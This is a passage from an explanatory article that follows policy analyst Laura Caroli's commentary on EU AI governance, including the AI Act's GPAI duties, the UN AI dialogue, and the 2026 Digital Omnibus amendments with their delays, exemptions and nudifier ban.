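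The duties for GPAI models took effect on 2 August without a pause. On 28 August, Caroli asked Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, about them in CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025). Sioli said that more than 25 companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Mistral's chief executive had asked for the two-year pause weeks earlier. Meta was the most prominent opponent. It had accused the EU of overreach and sought the Trump administration's help, according to an opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025).

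Caroli also used the interview to check what she and Uuk had written about enforcement. She asked whether signatories would have more freedom to introduce the measures internally. Sioli spoke of "a certain trust that goes in both directions" and compared the Code to a checklist that makes compliance easier to verify, but did not promise that freedom. Sioli added that companies that had not signed would have to answer more questions. These answers support the article's description of a dialogue, but do not fully support its suggestion that signing would give companies more time.

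When Caroli asked about rumours of delay, Sioli confirmed that companies wanted the high-risk rules postponed because they doubted that the standards would be ready. The Commission was still assessing this. Sioli blamed Europe's lag in AI on fragmented markets, including capital markets, and the lack of large European platforms with their own data and cloud computing, rather than on regulation. As evidence that companies still wanted to invest, Sioli cited 76 expressions of interest in building "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models.

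The Commission gained its powers to enforce the GPAI rules on 2 August 2026. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By autumn 2026 the dispute had shifted to whether the Commission was using these powers well. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, and Jahangir raised the question of resources again later that October.

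### The United Nations and the split between Washington and Beijing

Caroli's last known publication at CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, came out on 7 October 2025. She wrote it with Matt Mande, a research assistant at the centre. The United Nations had launched the dialogue on 25 September as an annual forum for governments, companies and other groups, alongside a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly had approved both by consensus in August. The forum cannot make binding rules and does not cover military uses of AI.

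The day before the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Caroli and Mande regard this as a sharper break than the American refusal to sign the Paris declaration, since the United States had supported international AI principles under both Biden and the first Trump administration. They explain that the new administration wanted to set standards in practice by exporting American technology, and believed that international bodies slowed innovation and were open to Chinese influence. China, by contrast, backed the UN process and presented itself as an ally of developing countries, which Caroli and Mande interpret as a way to gain influence and weaken American leadership.

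Caroli and Mande doubted that the dialogue could achieve much soon without the United States, which leads in the technology. They valued it mainly as a sign of political will and a place where developing countries could be heard. American companies did not entirely follow their government, as Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch. Caroli and Mande proposed the make-up of the scientific panel as a test. Many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries insisted that states should shape the panel.

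The dialogue went ahead in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a main theme was the widening technological gap between the two AI superpowers and everyone else. A month later, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed that summer's meetings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* and found that the rift Caroli and Mande had described was still growing.

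## Back in Brussels during the revision of the AI Act, from late 2025

### The return from Washington

Caroli left CSIS, probably in autumn 2025, at about the time the EU began to revise the AI Act she had helped negotiate. She was still publishing there in early October but had left by the time Bracy interviewed her about the Commission's November proposals. Neither she nor CSIS appears to have announced the date or the reason.

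No known source names her current employer. Her biography under a May 2026 article in Tech Policy Press describes her as a former CSIS fellow working "at the intersection of artificial intelligence and public policy". The site took longer to update its contributor page. Journalists who quoted her in 2026 identified her by her role in the AI Act negotiations rather than by a current job.

The IAPP published Bracy's interview with Caroli as a recording. The written introduction lists the topics, including the proposed changes to the AI Act and how she thought the negotiations would go, but none of her answers. Written records of her views on the revision begin in February 2026.

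### Why the Commission wanted more time

In the EU, an omnibus is a bill that amends several laws at once. The Digital Omnibus on AI was part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. It was mainly meant to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed that these duties start once standards and guidance were ready, but no later than December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also wanted to loosen companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, extend concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones, and give the AI Office more systems to supervise.

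The best argument for delay was the lack of standards. In May 2023, the European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, but they missed their deadline of August 2025. Standards are voluntary, but without them each company has to work out what the law's general requirements mean, and inspectors do not know what to check. Andrews reported in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that the standards bodies were by then aiming to finish by the end of 2026, months after the duties were due to begin. Some member states had also struggled to appoint their enforcement authorities. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, asked policymakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

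The cost argument was weaker. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and noted that the Commission had not fully assessed the proposals' likely effects.

In July 2025, Caroli had argued against a delay, but mainly for the duties on GPAI models, which had a Code of Practice to explain them. High-risk systems had nothing equivalent. In 2026 she criticised how the Commission handled the postponement and what it would lead to, more than the idea of postponing.

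### The missing guidelines

The Commission also missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. Caroli told Andrews that the guidelines were meant to provide clarity, and "It's just not there." She said the proposed delay made matters worse, because nobody could be sure whether it would pass or in what form. Companies had to prepare for the August deadline without knowing whether it would be postponed in time. She thought the Commission seemed to care more about the omnibus than about its existing obligations, and that this undermined confidence in the law.

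Her complaint about uncertainty remained valid until just before the original deadline, since the amendment entered into force only six days earlier, on 27 July. But dropping the proposal would not have solved the problem, because companies would then have had a firm date and no standards. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission published draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May, more than three months late.

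### Hiring systems launched before the deadline

By early April, Parliament and the Council had both adopted negotiating positions. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes three warnings from Caroli about how a deal between them might treat hiring software, AI in toys and "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

| Rules | Original start | New start |
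|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on nudifier systems and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Under Article 111, the AI Act does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Every hiring system launched during the extra 16 months is therefore exempt under the same condition. Caroli said such a system might stay outside the Act "indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, called the provision a loophole and said it gave companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early.

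The final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms her reading and makes the exemption broader than her example suggests. If a company has lawfully sold or put into service a single unit before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt as long as the design stays the same. A company that sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell the same tool to new private customers in 2031 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The employers who bought it would not have a deployer's high-risk duties either.

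Under the final law, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, although Soares gives the date as 31 December 2030. The stated reason for the exemption is to give providers enough time, but this does not explain why systems sold to private employers have no end date.

How many systems are exempt in practice will depend on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update their products often, and a company that replaced the model behind its rankings would probably lose the exemption. The AI Act's bans and EU data protection law also apply to older systems. Even so, Caroli was right about the legal position, and the negotiators did not close the gap after she and others had pointed it out.

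### A chatbot in a doll

Annex I of the AI Act divides the EU's product laws, such as those on toys and medical devices, into two lists. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in products covered by Section A. Most of the Act does not apply to AI in products covered by Section B, so the EU has to write similar requirements into each product's own law.

Industry groups argued that manufacturers of Section A products faced two overlapping sets of rules, and Parliament sided with them. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises Parliament's position as allowing lighter duties for products that sectoral laws already regulate. In *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, Caroli (2026) describes it as an attempt to take all these products out of the Act and leave the Commission to update the sectoral laws at an unspecified date.

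She saw a danger in the period before the EU added rules on AI to the toy safety law. "A chatbot in a doll could tell a child to do something harmful", she told Soares, and until then nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable. This goes too far, because EU product liability law already lets people claim compensation when a defective product injures them. But compensation comes after the harm, whereas the AI Act requires manufacturers to deal with risks before a product goes on sale. Even Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the omnibus, warned that moving AI into sectoral laws could delay standards and amount to deregulation, though he accepted that overlapping rules were hard for companies to manage.

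The whole amendment nearly failed over this dispute. A session on 28 April collapsed after about twelve hours, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. In Caroli's account, most governments had little sympathy for the exemption, but the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied other governments and the Commission for it in person, against the wishes of his coalition partner. France and Italy then moved towards Germany's position. The negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May that moved only machinery, one of twelve sectors, to Section B.

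Toys therefore stay under the AI Act, and the gap Caroli described does not affect them. The doll could still escape the high-risk rules, which start only in August 2028. The exemption for older systems also covers toys, so a doll first sold in 2027 could stay on sale unchanged.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", the category that makes AI in a product high-risk. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or user assistance no longer qualifies, but AI whose failure would endanger health or safety does. A toy company could argue that its chatbot is only entertainment, and a regulator could answer that bad advice to a child is dangerous. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where a product law that protects people equally well can apply instead of the Act's requirements.

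For machinery, the Commission has to add AI requirements to the sector's own law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the rules for other products. If the Commission is late, as it was with the guidelines on Article 6, there will be a gap in the rules for AI in machinery, as Caroli feared for dolls. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, calls the change "a dangerous carve-out for industrial AI".

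### The start of the nudifier ban

The Commission's proposal did not include the ban on nudifier systems. Caroli attributes the ban to the wave of sexual deepfakes that people made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in the winter of 2025–26, and she puts the number of cases in the millions. In April, Parliament and the Council both supported a ban but disagreed about when it should begin. McNamara told Soares that it could apply as early as July, while the Council wanted a date around February 2027. Caroli warned that the later date would mean "almost one year of harm".

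The negotiators chose 2 December 2026 as the ban's start date, about two months before the Council's date and four months after the amendment took effect. The wait was shorter than Caroli had feared but longer than it had to be. Victims still had some protection in the meantime because, as she wrote in May, the Digital Services Act, an EU directive on violence against women and national criminal laws already covered part of the problem. The ban added a duty on the companies that build the systems.

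Under that duty, a company cannot sell a system whose purpose is to produce such images. It also cannot sell a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatably produces them, unless the generator has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, had criticised earlier drafts for requiring "effective" safeguards without making clear what that meant. The final law gives examples, such as filters and training a model to refuse, and calls for safeguards that match the state of the art, but regulators will still have to judge each system separately.

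### Her verdict on the deal

Caroli's latest known statement on the subject is an analysis she published on 8 May 2026, the day after the deal. She called the process "a qualified success" because the negotiators had finished in time to replace the August deadline and had kept the changes fairly limited. She wrote that the core requirements for high-risk systems were essentially the same as before.

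Her sharpest political criticism was of the left in Parliament, for which she had once negotiated. In her view, it used its influence on the nudifier ban and relied on the Commission and the governments to block the exemption for regulated products. That strategy almost failed when Merz intervened.

Others were less satisfied, for opposite reasons. EDRi objected to the delays and the change for machinery, while Markeviciute (2026), in *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives. All eyes turn to Digital Omnibus*, reported complaints that the deal lacked ambition. Lagodinsky told Euronews (2026) that the EU could not keep reopening its laws and taking shortcuts.

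The European Parliament reported that it approved the amendment on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The original AI Act had received 100 more votes in favour in March 2024, with only 49 abstentions. The Council approved the amendment on 29 June.

The amendment lets companies use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in any AI system. The AI Act had allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Under the amendment's strict conditions, a company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Caroli saw this as a small part of a broader loosening in the second package of November 2025, which she calls the Data Omnibus. That proposal would narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data and recognise AI training as a "legitimate interest", which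 allows companies to process personal data without asking for consent. She expected the dispute over this package to matter more, with slower and possibly "far more disruptive" negotiations, because there was no deadline to force a quick compromise, Parliament was inclined to side with industry, and the German government was keen to help its struggling companies.
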